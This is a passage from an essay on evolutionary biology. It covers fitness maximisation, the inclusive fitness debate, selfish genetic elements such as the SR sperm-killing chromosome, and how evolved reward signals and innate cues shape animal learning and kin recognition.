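A simple game shows a different limit. Animals meet in pairs over food worth two extra offspring. Two "doves" share the food and get one extra offspring each. A "hawk" that meets a dove takes all the food. When two hawks meet, they fight. One gets the food and the other is injured and has four fewer offspring, so a hawk loses one offspring per fight on average. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk can expect 2 − 3p extra offspring and a dove 1 − p.

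In a population of doves, a lone hawk gets twice what the others get, so hawks spread. When hawks make up half the population, hawks and doves each gain half an offspring per contest. Neither can do better by switching, even though each would gain a whole offspring if all were doves. Paternotte (2020) makes the same point in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated.

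Organisms in this game still behave as if they were maximising their fitness, if "best" means best given what the others are doing. The same definition is needed for the fig wasps, because 25 sons is the best number only when the other mother also has 25. But this definition doesn't guarantee that evolution will reach an endpoint. In the earlier example of toxin-making bacteria, each strain outcompeted the one before it, and the population ended up back where it started. Birch notes that Grafen's links hold in such a cycle as well as they do in a steadily improving population, so they give no reason to think that steady improvement is more common than cycling.

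Some traits come close to maximising fitness, but only under special conditions. Birch suggests treating a well-designed trait as evidence that those conditions held in the species' past, which biologists can then check. On this view, maximisation has to be established for each trait, and that seems to be the most that the mathematics supports.

### The quarrel over inclusive fitness

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in a paper on how insects with sterile workers evolved. They argued that the theory rests on restrictive assumptions and that ordinary models of selection, which track gene frequencies, make it unnecessary. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) claimed more strongly that "no aspect of inclusive fitness theory is needed" to find out whether selection favours a mutation that changes social behaviour. More than a hundred biologists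 signed a reply to the 2010 paper, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* by Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), which defended the theory partly by tabulating its successes in explaining real behaviour.

The main technical objection is that inclusive fitness works only if the effects of social acts add up. Suppose that relatives with relatedness r = 1/2 hunt in pairs. An animal that cooperates loses two offspring, and its partner gains three. If both cooperate, each gains two further offspring, because a pair working together catches more than twice as much as one animal. If no one cooperates yet, Hamilton's rule gives rb − c = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so cooperation should not spread.

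Contrary to the simple rule, a rare allele that makes its carriers always cooperate will spread. Half of the carriers have a partner that also carries the allele, and these gain 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 offspring. The other half lose 2, so the average carrier gains half an offspring. One could credit the cooperator with some of the bonus, but two animals produce it together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

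Levin and Grafen accept all this, but reply that most mutations don't turn a creature that never cooperates into one that always does. Suppose an allele gives its carriers only a 1% chance of cooperating on a hunt. A carrier loses 0.02 offspring on average through its own cooperation and gains 0.015 from its partner's. Both partners will hardly ever cooperate on the same hunt, so the bonus adds just 0.0001. The allele declines, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Levin and Grafen argue that such small differences are normal in populations near equilibrium, and that large ones are most likely in bacteria, where a single gene more often controls a whole behaviour.

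The argument is good for most animals, though it shows that inclusive fitness is an approximation. The same hunters, with the same payoffs, evolve in opposite directions depending on the size of the mutation. Levin and Grafen don't deny this. They recommend counting offspring to predict gene frequencies exactly in a model. They still use inclusive fitness to explain design, and complain that its critics offer no replacement for that purpose.

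In 2015, Laurent Lehmann, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull modelled a population divided into local groups and asked whether, once no mutant could invade, individuals would behave as if they were maximising some goal of their own. They found no simple goal that described this behaviour in general, because an allele's success depends on what happens to its copies across many generations and bodies. But when selection was weak, individuals acted as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their own payoffs and those of others.

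Levin and Grafen, in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, re-examined models that had failed to find inclusive-fitness maximisation and found that they had not used Hamilton's definition. Some had added up the whole fitness of the actor and its relatives, which counts the same help twice. With Hamilton's definition, and mutations that only change the probability of an action, the models did show maximisation. The objection to double counting is fair, but the result still depends on mutations of that kind. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since each finds a simple goal only in a restricted range of cases.

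### One goal for the whole organism

As-if maximisation treats the whole organism as having one goal. This is reasonable when the organism has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all evolved because they contributed to a single goal, its fitness or inclusive fitness. A person needs something similar to count as an agent. If someone's aims conflict badly enough, or their actions keep defeating their aims, we can no longer say what they are trying to do.

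This is why talk of goals adds something to talk of functions. A biologist can assign a function to each trait separately, such as a meerkat's alarm call. Saying that the meerkat wants to warn its companions also implies that the call serves the same end as its other behaviour, such as finding food and raising young. An organism's traits and behaviour don't always serve a single end. Some genes spread at the expense of the body that carries them, and a parasite can make an ant climb a blade of grass, where a sheep will eat them both. Okasha thinks that most organisms have mechanisms that limit such conflict, so their traits usually do serve the same end.

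Wilson objects that, read strictly, the condition would rule out nearly every organism, since few are free of internal conflict. He recognises that Okasha doesn't intend it so strictly, but then unity is a matter of degree, and it becomes harder to say when a biologist should stop speaking of the organism's goal. But people often have conflicting desires, and we still treat them as agents. A matter of degree is good enough for the present question, because an organism whose traits mostly serve its inclusive fitness mostly behaves as a maximiser would.

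Here, as with the egg-eating honey bees, the biologist ascribes the goal to the animal. Sometimes the animal may also have a goal in mind. When a predator comes near its young, a piping plover drags a wing as if it were broken and leads the predator away. Carolyn Ristau found that plovers adjusted this display closely to the predator's position and movements, and argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the predator away. If she's right, the goal the plover has in mind is to move the predator, rather than to maximise its own fitness. The biologist's explanation, that the display increases the number of surviving offspring, would be just as true if the plover had no goal in mind.

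## Whose fitness counts when genes in one body conflict?

Treating a plover as a single maximiser assumes that its genes gain and lose together. They mostly do, but the exceptions are selfish genetic elements, the stretches of DNA mentioned earlier that raise their own transmission at the expense of the body's other genes. Where one is active in the plover, "the fitness of its genes" no longer refers to a single quantity.

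Geneticists have known about such elements for almost a century. As Ågren and Clark recount, Sergey Gershenson reported such an X chromosome in a fruit fly in 1928, and the botanist Gunnar Östergren argued in 1945 that certain extra chromosomes in plants are parasites that "need only be useful to themselves". Sequences that copy or move themselves around the genome make up 30% to 80% of the DNA of many animals and plants, though most of their insertions seem to do little harm.

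### A chromosome that kills sperm

In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a fruit fly common in the woodlands of western North America, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, as in humans. Half of an ordinary male's sperm carry his X and produce daughters, and half carry his Y and produce sons. Some males have a version of the X called SR, for "sex ratio", and in these males every sperm with a Y fails to develop. More than 95% of the sperm that develop carry SR, according to *Winter is coming*, a study that used the chromosome to trace paternity. The few that carry neither an X nor a Y produce sterile males. Biologists call this biased inheritance meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

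Suppose an ordinary male fathers 50 daughters and 50 sons, while a male with SR fathers 100 daughters. The ordinary male passes on 50 copies of his X and 50 of his Y. The male with SR passes on 100 copies of SR and none of his Y.

The remaining chromosomes, called autosomes, each go to half of a male's offspring whatever their sex, so SR doesn't change how many of his offspring inherit them. But once SR has made males scarce, sons have more offspring on average than daughters. If females outnumber males two to one and each daughter has two offspring, each son has four on average. An ordinary male with 100 offspring then has 300 grandchildren, while an SR male with 100 offspring has 200, so the SR male's autosomal genes reach a third fewer grandchildren. Measuring the male's fitness by his number of offspring misses this loss.

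Real SR males have another disadvantage, because SR kills half their sperm. *No evidence of sex-ratio meiotic drive associated with the X-linked In(1)Be inversion* describes SR chromosomes in general as having an advantage among sperm but possibly losing some of it through reduced male fertility. In the example, SR would gain nothing if the male fathered only 50 offspring.

Mitochondria, the energy-producing structures in cells, have a little DNA of their own, which usually passes only from mother to offspring. A mitochondrial mutation that harms sons but not daughters can therefore spread. Ågren and Clark describe a mutation that causes an eye disease mainly affecting men. One of the *Filles du roi*, the women who emigrated from France to Quebec in the 17th century, brought it with her, and many of her descendants inherited it.

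### Two parents' genes in one fetus

For most genes, the copies from the mother and the father are about equally active. But for a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants, one copy is silent or much less active than the other, depending on which parent it came from. This is called genomic imprinting. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, recount how the biologist David Haig explained it by counting each copy's relatives separately.

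Suppose a gene makes a fetus draw more food from its mother. The extra food eventually gives the fetus one more offspring, but the mother's later children, all by other fathers, have three fewer offspring between them. An allele that the fetus inherited from its mother has a one-in-two chance of being in each of those half-siblings, while a rare allele from its father has no chance.

| Allele in the fetus | Gain through the fetus | Loss through half-siblings | Net effect |
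| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the mother | 1 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | −0.5 |
| From the father | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Acts the same whichever parent it came from | 1 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | +0.25 |

Selection therefore favours an allele that makes the fetus take less from its mother when the allele is inherited from her and more when it is inherited from the father. In Haig's model, this process ends with one copy silent and the other active. For a gene that promotes growth, each reduction in the maternal copy's activity leads to an increase in the paternal copy's activity, until the maternal copy is silent. The fetus then has no backup if the active copy is defective, because the silent copy doesn't compensate.

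If all the mother's children had the same father, an allele from either parent would have a one-in-two chance of being in each sibling. Every allele in the fetus would then lose from the extra food, and the conflict would disappear. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) generalise the approach by treating genes as agents that maximise their own inclusive fitness. They say two genes conflict when their inclusive-fitness interests differ.

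Many imprinted genes are active in the brain. *Does intragenomic conflict predict intrapersonal conflict?* (2016) reports that Hamilton, Haig and the biologist Robert Trivers all suggested this might explain why people sometimes feel at odds with themselves, but it calls the idea speculation. A conflict over how much food a fetus takes can occur without a divided mind, since it requires only two copies of a gene with different levels of activity.

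### An ant that behaves for a fluke's benefit

An animal's behaviour can also serve genes outside its own genome. The lancet liver fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, lives as an adult in the bile ducts of sheep and other mammals. Its eggs leave in the dung, snails eat them, and ants pick up the larvae in slime that the snails expel. To reproduce, the fluke has to get from an ant into a grazing mammal, which doesn't normally eat ants.

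Most of the larvae form cysts in the ant's abdomen, but one settles in its head. *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface* used X-ray scans to show for the first time that this larva touches the ant's brain. In cool weather the infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, bites a petal and stays still, so that a grazing animal may swallow it by accident. Once the temperature rises above about 18°C, the ant lets go and climbs down, presumably to return to its nest, and repeats the cycle on later days.

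*Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics* (Li, Goater and Wasmuth, 2026) compared the brains of infected and uninfected ants at four points in this cycle. During the biting phase, adenosine, which helps regulate sleep and feeding in insects, was 190% higher in infected ants. Serotonin was lower in infected ants only when it was warm and they had let go. These correlations suggest that holding on and letting go involve different chemistry, but they don't establish that adenosine makes the ant hold on.

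The ant's genes don't conflict here, because being eaten by a sheep is bad for all of them. Her behaviour on cool evenings makes sense as a way of maximising the fluke's fitness, but not her own. It exists because flukes whose larvae caused it got into more mammals. To find out whose fitness a behaviour serves, a biologist has to ask which alleles spread because of it, and these may belong to another species.

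### The parliament of genes

If genes in one body can conflict, it is puzzling that predictions such as those for dung flies and fig wasps work so well. In the 1970s, the biologist Egbert Leigh offered an explanation he called the parliament of genes. A selfish element usually harms most of the other genes in the body, so selection favours any mutation in those genes that disables it. Because the other genes are far more numerous, one of them is likely to acquire such a mutation. Leigh called the few genes that gain from a distortion the cabal, and the rest the commonwealth. In this metaphor, each side's "votes" are the places in the genome where selection favours that side.

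Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modeled the idea mathematically. Every organism starts with the trait value that is best for the individual. Then a distorter appears, an allele that shifts the trait in a way that passes the allele to more offspring. The shift reduces a carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c_trait. A carrier with one copy passes the distorter to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its offspring instead of the usual half.

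Take t = 0.5 and c_trait = 0.2. For every 100 offspring of an ordinary organism, a carrier has 80, but 75% of these inherit the distorter, which makes 60. An ordinary allele with a fair chance would be in 50 out of 100. The distorter therefore spreads, even though it harms every body it is in. The general condition is

c_trait < t(1 − c_trait)

The left side is the distorter's loss from its carriers having fewer offspring, and the right side is its gain from biased transmission. Because 0.2 is less than 0.4, the distorter keeps spreading until every organism has two copies and the average organism leaves a fifth fewer offspring than before.

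Now a suppressor appears on a different chromosome. It switches the distorter off, at a cost c_sup to the individual, and acts only in bodies that contain a distorter. With c_sup = 0.05, organisms with the suppressor have 95 offspring for every 80 that the others have, so at first the suppressor increases by almost 19% per generation. It spreads when

c_sup < c_trait

The transmission bias t has dropped out because once everyone has two copies of the distorter, there is no other allele for it to displace, leaving only the harm. As the suppressor becomes common, the distorter loses its advantage, but suppressing it still lowers its carriers' fitness by 5%. Any remaining copies of the ordinary allele now do better, and in the model the distorter disappears and the trait returns to the value that is best for the individual.

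A weaker distorter can avoid this fate:

| | Weak distorter | Strong distorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transmission bias, t | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cost to the individual, c_trait | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Does it spread? | Yes (0.03 < 0.097) | Yes (0.2 < 0.4) |
| Does a suppressor with c_sup = 0.05 spread? | No | Yes |
| Lasting loss of offspring | 3% | None |

But once the weak distorter has spread through the whole population, a mutation can turn one copy into the strong version. That copy gains more from extra transmission than it loses from its carriers having fewer offspring, so the strong version replaces the weak one. The strong version then reduces its carriers' offspring enough for the suppressor to spread. Scott and West conclude that selection tends to strengthen distorters until suppressors can remove them.

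They also let new distorters and suppressors keep arising across the genome. If the cabal makes up a fraction θ of the genome, and distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is about θ/(1 − θ) of a distorter's full strength. They estimate that about 4% of a woman's genes, those on her X chromosomes and in her mitochondria, would gain from a surplus of daughters, so the average distortion would also be about 4% of full strength. Genome size doesn't change this result, because distorters and suppressors both arise faster in a larger genome.

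The evidence from sex ratios mostly fits. In another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, wild populations with stronger distortion also tend to have stronger suppression. An X-chromosome driver called *Paris* has spread through *D. simulans* across much of Africa in recent decades, and suppressors have spread a few years after it. Crosses between *Drosophila* species can produce skewed sex ratios that neither parent species shows, apparently because the hybrids inherit a distorter without its suppressor. In many plants, mitochondrial mutations stop the production of pollen, which is useless for passing on mitochondria, and genes in the cell nucleus have evolved to restore it.

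Scott and West accept that serious distortion can evolve, but argue that it is not the usual outcome. Their figure applies to each distorter separately, so the total loss could be larger. If distortion of each of ten traits reduced an organism's number of offspring by 3%, and the effects multiplied, it would leave 26% fewer offspring. They would answer that suppression probably reduces fitness by much less than 5%, because a cell can often destroy a distorter's messenger RNA before making any protein from it. That seems plausible, but the size of the remaining loss then depends on how much suppression reduces fitness, which is hard to measure.

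### A driver without a suppressor

SR itself is a harder case for the model. It is as strong as a sex-ratio distorter can be and more than a million years old, yet nobody found a suppressor in surveys from the 1940s to the 2010s (Price, Verspoor and Wedell 2019, *Ancient gene drives*). SR has not taken over in the wild either. It makes up about 30% of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border and becomes rarer towards Canada, where it is absent, and this pattern has barely changed in 80 years. Reduced male fertility may partly explain why SR has not spread further, although it has spread through laboratory populations and driven them extinct.

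Price and colleagues consider possible reasons for the lack of suppression. Researchers probably haven't missed a suppressor, because they have searched thoroughly in the right places. The driver seems to harm other genes enough for selection to favour a suppressor. The species can evolve suppressors, since a subspecies in Colombia has completely suppressed a younger driver. It is also unlikely that the necessary mutations failed to arise by chance in such a large population over such a long time.

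Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have survived earlier rounds of suppression. It sits within inversions, stretches of chromosome that run backwards and so rarely exchange genes with the ordinary X. Over a million years it could have accumulated defences there against one suppressor after another, until no single new mutation was enough to stop it. But they acknowledge that if the old suppressors have gone, the defences against them are no longer useful and should have decayed. For now, SR is evidence that the rest of the genome can fail to suppress a driver for a very long time. At least two other *Drosophila* species have X-chromosome drivers whose distribution has also stayed the same for decades.

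### Is the organism still one agent?

Okasha holds that biologists can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, which these conflicts call into question. In 1990 Dawkins called this problem the paradox of the organism. Organisms look like coherent, purposeful wholes, although their parts can sometimes gain by undermining them. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, argue that the organism can remain the main fitness-maximising agent because selfish elements often depend on the success of the body they are in, and because organisms can enforce cooperation.

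They also distinguish elements that distort transmission from elements that distort traits. An autosomal driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* kills rival sperm, but changing how the fly feeds or courts would help the driver spread only if it also helped the fly's other genes. A genome could therefore contain a lot of selfish DNA while the animal's behaviour still served a single end. Harm to the host limits such drivers, but Schenkel, Patten and Ågren show in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* that some mating systems and population structures weaken or remove that limit.

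Another response is to keep the language of agents and apply it to genes as well. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth objected to this in a 2006 book review, arguing that genes don't "want" anything and evolution is only a change in their frequencies. Ågren and Patten defend "licensed anthropomorphizing", a term they take from Grafen. A biologist may ask what she would do if she were a gene on the X chromosome, provided she then builds a mathematical model to test the answer.

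Their own example shows why the model is necessary. Patten found that alleles that help males can spread more easily on the X chromosome, if one copy in a male has as much effect as two in a female. This is surprising because an X spends two-thirds of its time in females, so we might expect it to evolve to benefit females at the expense of males. That argument is right about what would benefit the chromosome, but the outcome depends on the details of inheritance. Conflict can also be absent where intuition predicts it. Biologists have found hardly any conflict between the nucleus and chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants, even though chloroplasts have their own DNA and, like mitochondria, usually pass it on through one parent.

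In 2025 Ågren and Patten published a collection of essays, *The Paradox of the Organism*, whose contributors disagree about how seriously to take the conflict. According to Publishers Weekly's review, one of them argues that "conflict" between levels of an organism is a metaphor, and that selfish parts such as cancers are best seen as separate from the organism and its interests. This view preserves the organism's unity partly by definition, because any part that undermines the organism no longer counts as part of it. It fits a tumour better than it fits SR, because SR's inversions contain more than 2,100 genes and a male fly has no other X chromosome.

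### The majority interest of the genome

Scott and West use a definition that handles SR better. They take the "individual" in a phrase such as "the individual's interest" to mean the majority interest within the genome, so a distorter is still part of the fly but is in the minority. This is also a choice of definition, but whether the majority prevails is an empirical question, and the persistence of SR for a million years shows that it does not always do so.

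An organism can't be aligned with every gene it carries, but it can be aligned with the majority interest, which is a workable meaning for "the fitness of its genes". Most genes have a fair chance of transmission and act the same whichever parent they came from, so they usually gain from whatever raises the organism's inclusive fitness.

Most genes in the fetus gain a quarter of an offspring from the extra food, so an aligned fetus would take it, even though the alleles from its mother would do better if it didn't. If the half-siblings lost five offspring instead of three, most genes would lose a quarter of an offspring, and an aligned fetus would leave the food, even though the alleles from its father would do better if it took it. By the same standard, a male fly that produces only daughters in a population short of males isn't aligned with the fitness of his genes, although one of his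 chromosomes has very high fitness. The ant on her petal isn't aligned with the fitness of her genes either, at least until the morning warms up.

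## How do genes shape what an animal wants?

Genes affect an animal's behaviour mainly by building its nervous system in advance, since they cannot themselves detect that a berry is ripe or that a stranger is a cousin. The nervous system then has to cope with places, foods and companions that none of the animal's ancestors encountered.

Behaviour therefore adapts in two stages. Selection changes the genomes that build brains, and each brain then learns within a single life. The genome supplies some innate responses. For example, a mouse that has never met a hawk runs for cover when a dark disc expands overhead. The genome also supplies circuits that produce a reward signal, the brain's own rating of events as good or bad. A good rating makes the animal more likely to repeat what it was doing, and a bad one makes it less likely. Selection can also shape the learning rule. In *The Evolution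 of Learning*, the philosopher David Chalmers used simulated selection to produce small neural networks that could learn.

An animal can't learn all of its evaluations. To improve its sense of what is good, it would need a way to tell whether a change was an improvement, which would be another evaluation. Batali and Grundy (1996) conclude in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that at least one evaluation system must be innate to stop this regress. An animal also can't sense its fitness directly. According to *Learning and evolution*, its perceptions contain only very indirect information about how well it is doing, but evolution may be able to turn this information into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself.

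### Creatures that inherit their goals

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated both stages together. Their creatures lived on a grid with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. At each step a creature moved one square north, south, east or west. It died if it ran out of energy or a carnivore killed it. If it stored enough energy, it reproduced and passed on its genome with random mutations. Two creatures close together could have offspring that combined their genomes. Nobody scored the creatures, so their fitness depended only on how well they survived and reproduced.

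Each creature had two small neural networks, which took in numbers describing what it could see and how much health and energy it had:

- The evaluation network turned the situation into a single number for how good it was. The genome fixed this network for life, so it acted as a set of inborn goals.
- The action network chose the next move. The genome set only its starting state, and learning then changed it.

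Suppose a creature rates its situation at 0.4, then moves north and ends up next to a plant, where it rates its situation at 0.7. The rise counts as a reward, so the creature becomes more likely to move north in similar situations. A fall would have made it less likely to. The creature never finds out whether its ratings are good, so if its evaluation network gave high ratings to carnivores, the same procedure would train it to run towards them.

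Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both evolution and learning with populations that had only one of the two. They also tested creatures with fixed random networks and creatures that moved at random. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) reports that populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest before dying out. Those with only learning lasted almost as long, and those with only evolution died out much sooner.

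Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original paper gave few of the simulation's settings and no statistical tests. They ran each condition 4,000 times and stopped every run at 2,000 steps.

| Condition | Average survival in steps | Runs with survivors at step 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
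| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random, though selection had little time to work in 2,000 steps. A goal is also easier to inherit than a way of reaching it. A few numbers in the evaluation network can make it rate any nearby plant as good, but the action network needs a different response for each direction a plant might be in.

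Creatures that learned but inherited nothing did well, even though selection couldn't improve their evaluation networks, so it is hard to credit inherited goals with the result. The genes in Ackley and Littman's longest runs, which lasted millions of steps, are better evidence for the role of inherited goals. In early generations, the genes for rating nearby food as good stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for the starting state of the action network varied more. Selection was preserving the goal, and each creature was learning how to pursue it. Later the pattern reversed, because creatures approached food from birth and no longer had to learn this by valuing it. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes innate.

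They also reported an effect they called shielding. A creature with a good enough inborn action network could behave well even if its evaluation network was badly wrong, so selection did not correct the error. Selection therefore keeps an animal's inborn goals in line with fitness only while those goals affect its behavior.

Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluation network's task was easy because its inputs included health and energy, which determined which creatures died and which reproduced. In their own simulations, a creature faced 16 abstract situations, coded as four-digit strings of ones and zeros, and nothing marked which digits mattered for fitness. Populations in some of these worlds still evolved fairly accurate evaluations. The evaluations also tended to contain systematic distortions, which often made the creatures' behaviour more successful than accurate evaluations would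 have.

### The best reward was not fitness

A distorted evaluation can help because a reward signal has to teach a particular learner within a limited life. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a definition. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation. For a given learner and a given range of environments, the optimal reward function r* is the r that maximises

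E[F(h)]

where h is the history of one learner's life in an environment drawn at random, with r supplying its rewards. F(h) is the fitness that this life earns, and E is the average over environments. One might expect the best r to be a simple copy of F, with a reward for each gain in fitness and nothing otherwise.

They tested this on simulated agents, each living in a six-by-six grid with barriers it had to go around. One corner had food and another had water. Their locations differed between agents but stayed the same throughout an agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating made the agent not hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking itself added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step.

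The agent used a standard learning method called Q-learning. For each action in each situation, it kept an estimate of the total future reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tried a random one, and corrected its estimates as it went. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

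| Agent's state | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions produced fitter agents than any function based on hunger alone, and a reward function that simply copied fitness did very poorly. The best function penalised thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness.

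The penalty makes the benefit of drinking immediate. With the best reward function, a hungry agent's reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as it drinks. An agent whose reward depends only on hunger has to learn the value of water from a delayed and unreliable payoff. If food is in a neighbouring corner, the agent needs at least five moves to reach it from the water, and the chance that it is still not thirsty when it arrives is at most 0.9⁵, or 59%. Q-learning would learn the value of water given unlimited time, but the agent's life is finite.

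The size of the penalty matters too. Fitness peaked when the agent lost an extra 0.04 of reward per step for being thirsty as well as hungry. Agents with some other reward functions were thirsty far less of the time, but they were so keen to avoid thirst that they ate too rarely. An animal with a desire for each of its needs can still do badly if the desires have the wrong relative strengths.

In this task, the agents need water in every environment, and the reward function captures that need. The location of the water varies between environments, so the agents have to learn it. After enough experience, they went back and forth between the two corners.

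A second task produced something like play. Food was inside closed boxes, and once the agent opened a box, the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function for that version made it less unpleasant for a hungry agent to have a box half open than to have both boxes fully open or shut. Agents therefore spent the first half of their lives learning to open empty boxes, apparently for fun, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

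Singh and colleagues found these functions by trying every candidate, which evolution can't do. Their experiments show that a reward function that differs from fitness can serve fitness better than one that matches it. Biological evidence is needed to tell whether selection produces such functions in animals.

### Hunger, thirst and sickness

Brains do seem to penalise need. The hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates the body's internal state, contains cells called AgRP neurons, which become active when a mouse is short of energy. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat within minutes, and killing them in an adult mouse makes it stop eating. In 2015 Scott Sternson's laboratory found that mice learn to avoid flavours and places they experience while these neurons are active. The activity is apparently unpleasant, and so resembles the −0.05 penalty in the simulation. It drops when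 a hungry mouse merely sees or smells food. Neurons that drive thirst had a similar effect on learning.

These circuits can also change what an animal wants without any retraining. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. They then used drugs to severely deplete the rats of salt, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. Learning from past rewards alone can't explain this, because the salt water had always been unpleasant to them.

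A genome can't specify the flavour of every food that might make an animal ill, so animals have to learn which flavours to avoid. In 2025 Christopher Zimmerman, Ilana Witten and their colleagues reported how an inborn sickness signal becomes linked to the right flavour. They gave mice a drink with a new flavour and made them feel ill about half an hour later. Neurons in the hindbrain that signal sickness then reactivated the cells that had responded to the flavour in the amygdala, a region that helps animals learn about threats. The more strongly a cell was reactivated, the more its response to that flavour grew. Mice did not learn to avoid familiar flavours in this way. This inborn bias makes sense, because a food that an animal has often eaten safely is less likely to be the cause of its illness than one it has just tried.

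### How a chick finds its mother

Newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings need to stay near their mother but have never seen her. Soon after hatching, they become attached to a conspicuous moving object, which in nature is nearly always the mother. This process is called filial imprinting. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz became famous for goslings that imprinted on him and followed him instead of their mother.

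An inborn preference partly guides imprinting. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis hatched chicks in the dark and showed some of them a rotating red box and others a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. Each group came to prefer the object it had seen, but over the next day both groups shifted towards the fowl. Chicks that had seen neither object also came to prefer the fowl, as long as they had been able to run about. The chicks were attracted mainly to the head and neck, and a stuffed duck or even a polecat attracted them about as much as the fowl did. Damage to one part of the forebrain removed the learned preference but left the inborn one.

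The chick has a rough inborn template for something with a head and neck, and a learning process that fills in the details of one individual. A polecat also fits the template, but this is rarely dangerous because chicks usually hatch under a hen. Objects that chicks imprint on also act as rewards. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found in 1969 that day-old chicks and ducklings would learn to step on a pedal that switched on a flashing light of the kind they imprint on.

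A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, usually his father, and practises for weeks until he can produce a version of it. In a study published in 2025, Jonathan Kasdin, Vikram Gadagkar and their colleagues measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, in the singing circuits of young males. Dopamine rose when an attempt was closer than other recent ones to the song that the bird would eventually sing as an adult, and fell when it was further away. Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. The bird got no food for singing well, so the evaluation came from his own brain. Selection favoured birds that found it rewarding to match a song, but the song they matched depended on whom they had heard.

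### Recognising a brother or sister

Inclusive fitness depends on relatedness, which nobody can see directly. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) argues that a child couldn't learn from scratch which cues identify siblings. To discover that sharing a home predicts relatedness, the child would already have to know who its relatives were. The child also couldn't learn to avoid incest from the results, because the harm shows up only in the next generation. The paper concludes that selection must have supplied the cues.

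They proposed two cues that people use to recognize siblings. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, who is then very probably your sibling. This cue is reliable, but only older siblings can use it. The other is how many years two children live together while their parents look after them, which younger siblings can use as well. In their model, the brain combines these cues into a single estimate of relatedness, which governs both generosity and sexual aversion.

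To test the model, they asked more than 600 people about their families. Participants reported how often they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was. Those who had seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn reported high levels of help and aversion, however long they had lived with the sibling. For the other participants, more years together went with more help, more disgust and stronger moral disapproval.

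In 128 pairs of siblings, the older sibling's altruism correlated at 0.32 with having seen the younger one as a newborn, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Controlling for the years they had spent together lowered this to 0.22. Altruism also correlated with years together, at 0.24, but controlling for having seen the newborn lowered this to 0.04. The brain seems to ignore the weaker cue, years together, when it has the stronger one.

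These are modest correlations in self-reported data. The two cues also correlate with each other at 0.66, which makes them hard to separate, and some of the samples for moral judgements had only about 30 people. Lieberman and colleagues concede that an unidentified cue closely correlated with these two might be responsible. Ordinary fondness could explain why people help those they grew up with, but not why more years of shared residence also go with more sexual disgust. If a stable or traditional family produced both, living with a sibling of the same sex should also go with stronger disapproval of incest, and it didn't.

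The length of time people had lived with a sibling mattered more than whether they believed they were related. Years together predicted both altruism and sexual aversion, even towards siblings whom participants knew to be adopted or step-siblings. A man can help his adopted brother because he cares about him, without any view about shared alleles, and he cares partly because of childhood cues that once tracked relatedness.

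### Gene/brain alignment

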